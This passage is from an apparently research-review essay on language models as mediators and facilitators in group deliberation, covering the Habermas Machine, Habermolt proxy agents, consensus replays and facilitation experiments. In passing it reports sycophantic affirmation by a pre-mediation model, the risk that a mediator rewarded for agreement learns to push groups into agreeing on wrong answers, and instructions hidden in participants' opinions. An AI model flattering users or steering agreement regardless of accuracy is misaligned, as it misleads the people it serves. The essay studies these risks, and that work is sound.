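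The comparison also lacked a group without a facilitator. The playbook's clearest effect was to make the model speak less, so friction may have been lower because the model intervened more skilfully, or just because the expert prompts had made it interrupt too often. A silent facilitator might have done as well as one using the playbook. Randomly assigning groups to the expert prompts, the playbook or no facilitator would help separate these explanations.

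Enríquez and colleagues' warning about satisfying users applies directly to one learned rule, which is that the facilitator should not look for hidden disagreement when a group has quickly and enthusiastically settled on one option, because participants see this as stirring up conflict. Under another rule, the facilitator should challenge people who give way early in a discussion and ask for their original reasons. The facilitator has to decide which kind of agreement it is seeing, and its choice can affect what the group does next. The facilitator can therefore influence the result even when people write their own agreement. In a charity-allocation task, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) found that model facilitators shifted where the money went without increasing consensus.

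## The case against making agreement the target

Mediators and selection rules are designed to find statements people will accept, and developers often judge facilitators by whether the group reaches a decision. Some political theorists and philosophers think this aim leaves out much of what makes deliberation worthwhile. They make three main arguments, mostly against the Habermas Machine, and answering one may not answer the others. The first is that people need to give reasons to each other, the second is that a discussion can succeed without ending in agreement, and the third is that whoever builds the system makes political choices on the participants' behalf.

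### Giving reasons to one another

In theories of deliberative democracy, a collective decision is legitimate because free and equal citizens have argued about it in public. They question each other's reasons and may change what they want as a result. Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them. By Palomo Hernández's count, participants act only four times, always alone. Anyone who changes sides has read a text that the system selected because it predicted people would accept it, but has not argued with another participant.

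Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, compares deliberating through a machine to sitting in isolated pods in Communications of the ACM. Sætra thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction that the machine avoids, because disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others care about. Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether members came to trust or respect one another. Sætra also worries that people who see the model as neutral may examine its statements less critically.

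Participants in the Habermas Machine's procedure exchange some reasons. The group statements include members' arguments, a critique can lead to a revision that everyone reads, and participants often said in surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints. But if someone writes that a lower speed limit would ruin their business, nobody can ask how, and the writer never finds out whether anyone was convinced. Participants can also learn about a viewpoint without coming to respect the people who hold it.

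Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" at the 2025 talk after Jose L. Marti of Pompeu Fabra University asked whether it helps people reach agreement through argument or just refines the common ground they already have. The GovLab reports that Tessler also pointed to hybrid models, which would use AI but keep important parts of ordinary discussion.

A hybrid would answer this first objection if people talked early enough to change what they want and could still reject the draft. It would also lose some of the machine's advantage in scale, because someone would have to organise many small discussions.

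### Whether deliberation should end in agreement

The DeepMind researchers named their system after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credited with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. According to an account quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), Habermas had not given permission to use his name and was "horrified" to hear of the scheme.

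Palomo Hernández argues that the researchers misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory. Habermas distinguishes communicative action, in which people are open to reaching agreement, from strategic action, in which they try to impose a position they have already chosen. He thought public debate requires this openness, but people can be open to agreement and still end up disagreeing. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and held that the outcome of deliberation might be mistaken, so people must be free to reopen it. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), Oleart and Palomo Hernández also deny that Habermas wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus.

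Suppose the five people discussing speed limits argue honestly for an hour and discover that two of them put safety above journey times, the other three don't, and further argument won't change this. On Habermas's account, as these critics read it, the discussion may have gone well. A system that measures success by endorsement would count it as a failure, but not if all five had endorsed a paragraph about enforcement near schools without understanding why they disagreed.

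The designers' reading of Habermas has some basis. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the theory as holding that a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. But that is a test of what people could accept under ideal conditions, and what they endorse after a short online exercise is weak evidence of that. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the resulting agreement. According to Zaghouani, Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, which requires that they can contest how others represent their views.

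The system can be useful even if its name rests on a misreading of Habermas, and its designers have a reply that doesn't depend on him. They say a statement can record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, or members can accept an outcome as fair without liking it. This answers Palomo Hernández's charge that the design prevents a group from concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable, because the model could write a statement reporting that conclusion. The designers also treat every statement as a proposal, so they don't claim that the result is final.

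The Habermas Machine's training does little to favour an accurate account of a disagreement. The system picks the statement it predicts will win the group's vote, so it picks an accurate account only if it expects that account to be popular. A vague sentence that each side can read in its own way might do just as well. Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that approval alone can't show whether a statement is a real advance or just vague enough to hide the dispute.

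Lazar and Manuali also doubt that democratic politics is short of proposals. They think an open enough debate will produce enough of them, and that whether a compromise succeeds depends on the competing interests. Their view seems more plausible for national politics than for a residents' association, where perhaps nobody has time to draft a compromise. The Habermas Machine's experiments can't settle the question, since the participants had no real interests at stake.

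Zaghouani proposes changing what the system optimises. Each candidate statement s would receive the score

α · Endorse(s) + β · Coverage(s) + γ · Diversity(s) − δ · Erasure(s)

Coverage measures how well the statement reflects each cluster of opinion, and Diversity measures how well it reflects the minority clusters. Erasure measures the extent to which it omits important criticisms. The four Greek letters set how much each part counts. Every statement would also have to include a line naming the group's unresolved conflicts. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them and would have to ratify the final text.

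This proposal has not been tested in an experiment. The last three measures depend on how similar two passages are in meaning, so a statement might score well by mentioning an objection and then dismissing it. But the proposal makes endorsement one target among several. Someone would still have to choose the weights, and Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and representatives of the participants agree on limits for them before the deliberation starts.

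### Who chooses the target

The Habermas Machine's designers made the equivalent choices themselves. Palomo Hernández says they judged the process by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, as if these were neutral standards. But a more efficient process is an improvement only if the steps it leaves out were unimportant. Fairness depends on the choice of rule, which can decide whether four enthusiastic members outweigh one who strongly objects.

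The researchers also influenced the topics, because they wrote the examples from which a language model generated the questions. One example asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and another asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" taxes on corporations. Palomo Hernández notes that "further" can imply that these taxes have already gone up a lot. The political scientist Robert Dahl held that the members of a democratic association must control its agenda. But as Palomo Hernández acknowledges, the question generator isn't really part of the machine, and a group could bring its own question.

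The designers reply that their voting rule is at least open to inspection, unlike the advantage confident speakers have in a meeting. That doesn't answer the complaint about who decides, because participants can inspect a rule without the power to change it.

Lazar and Manuali add that people can inspect only part of such a system. They value democracy partly because a transparent procedure gives the losers a reason to accept the result. Losers can check a show of hands by counting, but they can't reproduce a language model's reasoning or rule out bias or tampering, such as instructions that a participant has hidden in an opinion.

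The Habermas Machine is less open to this objection than a system without a human vote, because its participants rank the last few statements themselves and anyone could check the count of their rankings. But participants can't check in the same way why the model wrote those statements, or why it predicted that people would prefer them to the other drafts.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object to the machine's owner. They think technology companies are interested in such products to "citizenwash" their pursuit of profit, but they note that the designers say they don't intend to use the machine publicly. Motives are hard to establish from outside, and Lazar and Manuali set them aside. The argument about who chooses doesn't depend on the builder's motives, because even a builder with good intentions would be making political choices for other people.

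Oleart and Palomo Hernández also object to citizens' assemblies, so using the machine within one would not satisfy them. They say assemblies treat participants as separate individuals and leave out the parties, trade unions and social movements through which people exert collective power. They observed some of the European Union's citizens' panels, including one on virtual worlds in 2023. The organisers of that panel gave participants headsets for a session in a virtual European Commission, but ran it almost entirely by video call. At another panel, organisers used an AI image generator to create portraits of people who might benefit from a policy. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panels.

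Other critics would accept a limited role for AI. Sætra wants it to support human discussion, so a well-designed hybrid might be enough. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions but use them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

### Sending a model in your place

All three arguments apply more strongly when models replace the participants as well as the mediator. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Michiel Bakker, who worked on both DeepMind mediators, is one of the authors. A deliberation on Habermolt works like this:

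1. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views, which it can use in any later deliberation.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations. It joins those where it judges that its notes are good enough, and writes an opinion for the user. The user can also choose a deliberation and have the agent conduct an interview on that topic first.
3. The agents read one another's opinions. An agent can write a candidate group statement if it thinks an important position is missing.
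4. Every agent ranks the statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner. When a new statement arrives, the system places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider.
5. Users can correct their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another model considers most likely to misrepresent them.

The appeal is that people could have a say in many decisions they would otherwise miss. When Low and colleagues wrote their report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

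The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. On a scale where 1 means the same in meaning, the average similarity within the same deliberation was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive.

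The models' habits may therefore be replacing some of the information the agents have about their users. But only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Similarity is also an indirect measure of accuracy, since users who agree with each other should have similar opinions.

Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may never have checked what their agents submitted. Correcting an agent's notes changes only what the agent does later, so users must find and fix its past mistakes one by one.

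Low and colleagues also had two AI judges compare Habermolt's winning statements with statements produced in nine other ways. Both judges rated Habermolt's as the most representative of the users, but gave them average scores of only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements produced by asking a model once for a specific statement scored 3.9 and 2.9. This supports the critics' worry that the statements people can most easily accept don't commit them to much, though AI judges are a weak substitute for the users. The judges also disagreed about whether the specific statements represented people well. One preferred them to an ordinary model summary in 26% of clear comparisons, and the other in 87%.

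Lazar and Manuali concede that an AI agent might follow a person's preferences more faithfully than a politician does. Their deeper objection is that the person no longer takes part, and so can't come to see an issue differently by dealing with people who disagree. Low and colleagues consider it an open question whether using an agent prevents this change. A user might change their mind after reading the winning statement, but there is no way to tell from the site whether the cause was the statement or something the user read elsewhere. When a user edits an opinion, it is also unclear whether they have changed their mind or are correcting the agent's mistake.

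### Replaying 100 human groups

Low and colleagues mention a strict standard from earlier research, under which an agent represents someone faithfully only if it reaches the collective outcome the person would have reached. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, ran a related test that compared groups of agents with real groups that had already discussed the same problem.

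The problem was the Wason card task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People must choose which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose wrongly at first.

Shao took 100 groups from a public collection of online discussions and created one agent for each participant. Each agent started with the answer its participant gave before the discussion, but did not see what the participants then said. The agents could speak or pass in each round and gave final answers at the end. Shao ran them on DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, both in an ordinary chat mode and in one that reasons before replying.

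It was hard to measure how often the people agreed because about a fifth of them never posted a message. The share of groups in full agreement ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao counted these silent members. The fairest comparison may be the 45 groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode, gaps of 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points. When Shao used only the answers people had submitted, in 98 groups, the gaps were 34.0 and 43.9 points.

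Shao chose these two comparisons after seeing the data, which is usually a reason for caution. But the comparison planned in advance gave even larger gaps, of 62 and 72 points, partly because it counted the earlier answers of people who stayed silent as their final ones.

The agents also agreed on wrong answers. Shao repeated the test, replacing the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so the models could not rely on having seen the standard answer.

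| Groups in full agreement | On the right answer | On a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (strictest count) | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Agents, chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% |
| Agents, reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% |
| Agents, chat mode, reworded puzzle | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Agents, reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 24.7% | 74.0% |

In reasoning mode, agreement remained almost total after the puzzle was reworded, but most of it shifted to wrong answers. No one could have detected this from the level of agreement alone.

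The two modes seem to reach agreement differently. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another on the original puzzle, full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on the messages. In reasoning mode, full agreement was 91% even without messages, because the agents had mostly solved the puzzle the same way on their own.

These results come from one logic puzzle and mainly one model, though Qwen3-14B, a model from another family, also agreed more often than people did. A logic puzzle, unlike a dispute about sugar taxes, has a right answer that can draw the agents together. In a much smaller test, Shao used agents to replay a classroom discussion that 20 people in five groups had held in Japanese about the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents held on to their starting opinions more than the people had.

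### Why simulated groups are risky training data

Real groups are expensive, so a developer might instead train a mediator on thousands of simulated groups and reward it whenever the members agree. The replay suggests how this training might go wrong, although Shao did not train a mediator.

In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, nearly half of the human groups remained divided, compared with fewer than one in 20 of the agent groups in reasoning mode. A mediator practising on those agents would rarely meet a lasting disagreement. If it were rewarded for agreement, clumsy and skilful interventions would earn almost the same reward, so it would learn little about dealing with people who don't give way. It would also be rewarded when a group agreed on a wrong answer.

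Running more simulations would not help, because the error is mostly in one direction, so it doesn't average out. A fixed correction might not help either, since the hiring discussion suggests the error can reverse when the question is about values. The risk is probably smaller for a reward model that learns from real people's ratings of statements, as the DeepMind models did, because it doesn't depend on how simulated people influence each other.

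Simulation can still be useful when the simulated players behave like people, as it was in developing Koster and colleagues' rule for sharing money. A similar precaution for a mediator would be to check that the simulated groups stay divided about as often as real groups do on the same kind of question, then test the trained mediator with people.

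## Whether groups with a model agree more or decide better

A model could help a group in at least three ways, by making its members agree more often, improving their decision, or leaving them more satisfied. Any of these can happen without the others. The Habermas Machine raised agreement by about eight points on questions such as compulsory voting, but those questions have no independent answer that would show whether the groups' conclusions improved. To test for better decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer or a deal they can score.

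### A hiring decision with a right answer

The clearest improvement in decisions comes from a November 2026 experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues recruited 414 people online, split them into 138 groups of three, and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a professorship. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that members could find the right answer only by pooling facts that each held privately.

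Each candidate had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and citations. The right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and participants knew this rule. Everyone saw the ratings for four attributes, and each member also saw two that the others could not. The members could therefore count different numbers of exceptional ratings:

| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
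|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Before talking, each member has reason to favour a different candidate. Groups often fail at such tasks because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

The groups talked by text for at least five minutes, and then each member voted separately. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, and each then received a $1.50 bonus on top of $2.80 in base pay. The researchers randomly assigned 46 groups to no facilitator, 46 to a model that wrote to the whole group, and 46 to a model that wrote to each member privately.

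### How the model chose when to speak

The facilitator consisted of two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 with different instructions. One judged whether a message would help, and the other wrote it:

1. The system checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds.
2. The evaluator model scored a summary, a nudge and an objection from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score was above 70, the writing model produced that kind of message, in fewer than 75 words.
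4. If someone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again.

A summary scored higher when people were discussing several attributes at once or asking what they had covered. A nudge, which invites someone to contribute, scored higher when a member had been silent for the last eight to ten messages. An objection, which made the case for a rival candidate, scored higher when the members agreed quickly and nobody questioned the choice. The instructions lowered the score of any action the facilitator had taken recently.

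The model received only the candidate ratings that members typed into the chat, so it could not identify A as the right choice on its own. But its instructions helped it a good deal. The public version had a list of all ten attributes and which member knew about each. The summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which is how to find the right answer, so once a group had shared enough facts, it could read the answer off the summary. A real hiring committee could seldom give a model such a complete list, and its members might not agree on how to count.

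### Where the extra correct decisions came from

Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for the right candidate, compared with 56.5% with either version of the model. The experiment was fairly small, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

The paper also reports how much the model raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate. Those figures imply the following split:

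| Groups out of 46 | No facilitator | Private model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Far fewer groups stayed divided when a model facilitated. Among the groups that did agree, the share choosing the right candidate was 65% without a facilitator, 70% with the private model and 68% with the public one. The model therefore increased agreement much more than it improved the choices of groups that agreed. The extra agreement was still useful, because groups choosing at random would have been right only a third of the time. But if the groups had decided by majority vote, some of the 23 divided groups might have chosen the right candidate anyway, and the model's advantage could have been smaller.

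Sharing information explains only part of the gain. In some groups, at most one member had seen enough by the end to work out that A was best. Even so, 25 of the 56 such groups with a model voted unanimously for A, compared with 6 of the 28 without one. Some members may have trusted the person who knew, and others may have guessed.

The bonus also gave people a reason to join the others even if they privately disagreed, since nobody could earn it by holding out alone. All three conditions offered the same bonus, so it can't explain the difference between them by itself, but it may have made groups more responsive to a model that helped them settle on one candidate. For a given length of discussion, groups with a model sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice.

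The researchers also excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member didn't cast a final vote. If the facilitator affected who stayed to the end, excluding these groups could have skewed the comparison.

### Private and public versions

The two versions did equally well, though the discussions differed. Groups with the public model mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six privately held ratings for candidate A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with the private model mentioned 1.9, which was not significantly more than in groups without a facilitator. But they repeated facts everyone already had about half as often as those groups, after the researchers adjusted for how much each group said.

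Participants rated the public facilitator higher than the private one on all eight questions about the facilitator, and seven of the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how much they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people with the private version disliked that each member received different messages. As in a mediator's caucus, members can't check what the facilitator has told the others.

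These groups succeeded more often, but neither version improved their ratings of the discussion, such as how well it flowed, or made the task feel less demanding.

### More facts but no better decisions

An earlier experiment with a similar task found almost the reverse. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five chose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's older GPT-4o. The model posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of each city's pros and cons.

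Groups with the model mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed something new in 61% of groups with the model, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But 23% of groups with the model chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups, 30% of groups with a human facilitator and 21% of groups with the reminder. These differences could be due to chance. Compared with unaided groups, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 percentage points in the share choosing the best city to a rise of about 7, so they conflict with the 24-point gain in the hiring task.

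The researchers defined the best city as the one with the highest score, adding a point for each good fact and subtracting one for each bad fact. If the groups with the model had applied this rule to the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Many groups therefore mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but chose another. This may be partly because each member's own facts made the same wrong city look best. Members may also have reasonably given some facts more weight than others, while the scoring rule weights them all equally.

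Participants rated the model higher than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but found it more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators.

A model can also improve decisions by supplying information of its own. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), teams of four predicted the winners of contests, with or without AI agents that contributed information to the discussion. The share of correct predictions was 60.0% without the agents and 76.4% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The agents may have supplied useful information, but the result is not evidence that people pooled their own knowledge any better.

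### Calmer disputes and better deals

Researchers can score the deal that settles a dispute by how much each side got of what it wanted, even though the dispute may have no right answer. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer believes the seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, while the seller believes the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

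The researchers randomly assigned 59 sellers to have no mediator, 55 to have a model as mediator and 50 to have a human mediator, a novice recruited online. A smaller version of GPT-5 judged when to intervene, and the full version wrote the messages. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues according to how much each one mattered, and both kinds of mediator could see the two sides' priorities.

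These points show when a trade would help both sides. The buyer put 57 points on a refund, 16 on removing the seller's review, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. Suppose the seller puts 50 on removing the buyer's review, 20 on avoiding a refund, 15 on keeping its own review up and 15 on an apology. Splitting the difference with a partial refund and leaving both reviews up gives the buyer 42.5 points and the seller 25. Both do better with a full refund in exchange for removing only the buyer's review, which gives the buyer 57 points and the seller 65.

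The model did not make agreement significantly more likely. Disputes ended with someone walking away in 47.3% of cases with the model, 54.2% without a mediator and 58.0% with a human mediator.

When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputes mediated by the model tended to end with a higher combined score than those mediated by people, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The researchers scored a walk-away as zero, so a higher score could reflect more deals as well as better ones. The model suggested trades at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, which may explain the difference. The analysis left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that the two sides did better with the model than they would have alone.

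The evidence on emotion is somewhat stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the model spoke to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke. Anger often subsides on its own after a peak, so the researchers also had the smaller model mark the points in unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points either.

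The drop was small, however, and was measured only between the messages on either side of an intervention. Another language model scored the messages for negative emotion, combining anger, sadness and fear. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

The main limitation is that GPT-4o always played the buyer. A real customer might reject a trade that GPT-4o would accept. GPT-4o may also respond more readily to another model's suggestions than to a novice human's, so some of the calming effect on sellers could have come from the buyer's replies. The experiment would need people on both sides to rule this out.

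In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), 344 people negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one half of the experiment, a model interviewed each person confidentially after the pair had made a deal, then proposed a revision, which replaced the original deal only if both accepted. Participants in these pairs were more satisfied with their final agreement than those in the comparison pairs, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and thought it fairer. Either person could keep the original deal, so nobody had to rely on the model's judgement of what was good for them. Some of the added satisfaction may have come from the interview itself, since the comparison pairs weren't interviewed.

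A model might also prepare people before they negotiate, which mediators call pre-mediation, but the evidence for this is still weak. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) had 38 students prepare for a dispute with roommates by talking to either a model or a professional mediator. Both raised the students' trust and their confidence in a good outcome. But 36.6% of the model's messages affirmed the student's statements, about twice the professionals' rate. New instructions reduced this to 16.8% in a second test with 22 students. In the first test, the issues also became slightly more important to students who had talked to the model and less important to those who had talked to a professional, which could make a compromise harder or easier to reach. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the study doesn't show whether this preparation leads to better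 deals.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in many ways at once. The table includes two experiments from the discussion of facilitation: Li and colleagues' test of a chatbot that prepares people for a policy discussion, and the charity choice in Liu and colleagues' GUIDE experiment. It also includes the task in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, where groups divided a donation among charities.

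| Task | Compared with | Discussion time | Reward | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a job candidate | No facilitator | At least 5 minutes | Bonus for a correct unanimous vote | Correct unanimous votes rose from 32.6% to 56.5% |
| Choose a host city | No facilitator, a reminder or a human | 10 minutes | Flat pay | More facts shared, but no significant change in correct choices |
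| Settle a purchase dispute | No mediator or a novice human | At least 8 messages | Bonus for a good deal, none for walking away | Less negative emotion, but no significant change in walk-aways |
| Divide a charity donation | No facilitator | 5 minutes | More influence over a real donation for groups that agreed | No significant change in agreement |
| Discuss a policy | An unrelated video or reflection alone | 10 minutes, after 7 of preparation | Bonus for the most active participants | Better-rated discussion |
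| Choose a charity (GUIDE) | A model with different instructions | Up to 10 minutes | Donation if unanimous | No significant change in agreement |

Different ways of counting success may explain much of the conflict between the hiring and city experiments. In the hiring task, a divided group automatically failed, and half of the unaided groups were divided. In the city task, members reported what their group had decided, and the researchers accepted the majority's answer. All five members gave the same answer in about 90% of groups. A facilitator that mainly helps people settle on one option could therefore improve the hiring results a lot, but the city results very little.

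Members of the hiring groups also started with facts that pointed to three different candidates, so they had something to argue about, and one member had good reason to favour the right candidate from the start. In the city groups, everyone's initial facts pointed to the same wrong answer. The hiring groups had a simple rule for finding the best candidate and earned more if they chose correctly. The city groups had to weigh facts such as humidity against friendly residents, and they were paid the same whatever they chose.

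The facilitators differed too. The hiring facilitator ran on a newer model, chose when to speak and could argue against an emerging consensus, while the city facilitator posted on a timer and wasn't instructed to challenge anyone. Objections alone probably don't explain the hiring result, since they reached 76% of participants with the public version and only 56% with the private one, yet the two versions succeeded equally often. Longer discussion doesn't explain it either, since the city groups had ten minutes and the typical hiring group took less than eight.

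Some of the other null results have simpler explanations. The groups dividing a donation already had a typical agreement score of about 91 out of 100 after their first discussion, so there was little room to raise it. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. GUIDE's test had no unaided groups to compare with.

None of these experiments varied the possible causes one at a time. Córdova and colleagues suggest a harder version of their task in which all members initially favour the same wrong candidate. Such groups could agree easily without help, so a rise in correct choices would be much better evidence that the model had improved their judgement.

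## Whether minority views survive in the result

A model can help a group agree more often, or make better decisions, while the same few members lose every time. To detect this, researchers need to measure how fair a group statement is to the minority. They have several measures, and a statement can score well on one and badly on another.

### Four measures of fairness

Researchers mostly rely on these measures:

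- The lowest endorsement is the rating from the least satisfied member.
- The minority weight estimates, from text embeddings, how much the statement draws on the minority's opinions.
- Members can judge how well the statement represents their own view.
- Outsiders can read the opinions and judge whether the statement summarises them fairly.

Suppose one of the five people discussing speed limits wants lower limits because of pollution. A statement could describe that argument accurately and then reject it. This person might say the statement represents their view fairly and still strongly disagree with it. All five would probably endorse a statement that said only that roads should be safe for everyone, but it would represent none of their opinions.

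The measures also gave different results in the Habermas Machine experiments. Members preferred the model's statements to the human mediators', but when Tessler and colleagues asked 155 outsiders to rate both, the ratings showed no significant difference in fairness or in coverage of the minority view. The paper's one-page summary lists perceived fairness among the model's advantages. The closest result in the main text is that outsiders thought the model's statements less likely to express the writer's own opinion. This suggests neutrality, but a neutral statement can still omit a minority view.

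The minority weight rose from 0.29 to 0.36 after the critiques. It in effect measures how far a statement has moved from the majority's average position towards the minority's. If the majority is at 1 and the minority at −1, a statement at 0.42 has a minority weight of 0.29. A vague statement that leaned neither way would be at 0 and have a weight of 0.5, even if it contained no minority arguments. The positions are also rough, since they explained only 41% of the variation in the stances people reported. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research warning that systems may suppress minority viewpoints even when their summaries are similar in meaning.

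After 66.6% of rounds, participants chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view. But people in the majority made up 71% of participants, so their choices alone could account for that figure.

The lowest endorsement comes directly from the person the group is most likely to have ignored. But it is hard to raise deliberately. Bakker and colleagues' minimum rule did not do so reliably.

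### Summaries of hundreds of opinions

A public consultation may collect hundreds of opinions, and a short summary has to leave out most of the detail. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models represented individual contributors at this scale. It used ten questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees and how to improve tipping, and 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion on each.

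Five of the models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, gave their own opinion on the question before reading the summary. They rated from 1 to 5 how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. Because the raters' own opinions were not among those summarised, a low rating could mean either that the model had left out their view or that nobody in the sample had shared it.

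Rating every summary from every contributor's point of view would have taken too many people, so the researchers trained a small judge model on most of the ratings. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, the model predicts the four ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. All of the study's comparisons between minority and other opinions use these predictions.

The researchers identified minorities in two ways. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and counted those who answered yes as the minority. They also used software to find opinions that were unusual in meaning. On tariffs, they grouped opinions into supportive, opposed and neutral, and the software picked the most isolated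 tenth of each group.

All the models represented the opinions of people who identified themselves as being in the minority less well than other people's. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For the unusual opinions that the software found, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs, 0.04 on AI, and 0.036 in a wider test on all ten original questions. Randomly chosen opinions had a gap of only about 0.001, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain the result. On the raters' five-point scale, a gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 points and 0.08 is about 0.6.

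Some of this gap may be appropriate. One of the unusual opinions came from someone who used AI for help with brewing kombucha. A summary that gave each of 1,000 opinions equal space would have no room for that opinion, and a good judge would give the summary a low score for how well it represents this person.

The study identified minorities in two ways, neither of which matches the ordinary political meaning of the word. Software selected people with rare reasons on each side of the tariff question, regardless of which side had fewer supporters. One person it selected thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The other method selected people who felt outnumbered, but they often held common opinions, such as being unsure about tariffs and wanting more data. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. The study is therefore evidence about people with unusual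 reasons and people who feel isolated, but it doesn't show whether summaries neglect the losing side of a vote.

The researchers' prompt asked only for an overall summary and did not mention minority views. Better prompts might help. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found in *REFER* that models, especially large ones, wrote fairer summaries when the prompt had them work with the frequencies of the opinions.

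The order of the opinions did not seem to matter. The appendix to *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that, in a test of two models with up to 1,000 opinions, no position in the list gave opinions a consistent advantage. The paper's introduction nevertheless includes order among the models' biases. The summaries' scores rose with the number of opinions up to about 100, then levelled off.

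### How far to trust an automatic judge

The judge model's scores for representation correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings. General-purpose models did worse. Without examples, none had a correlation above 0.4 on any measure, and GPT-5 reached 0.37 for representation after seeing five examples. But when the researchers tested the judge model on two new topics, phones in schools and flexible working, its correlation for representation fell to 0.20.

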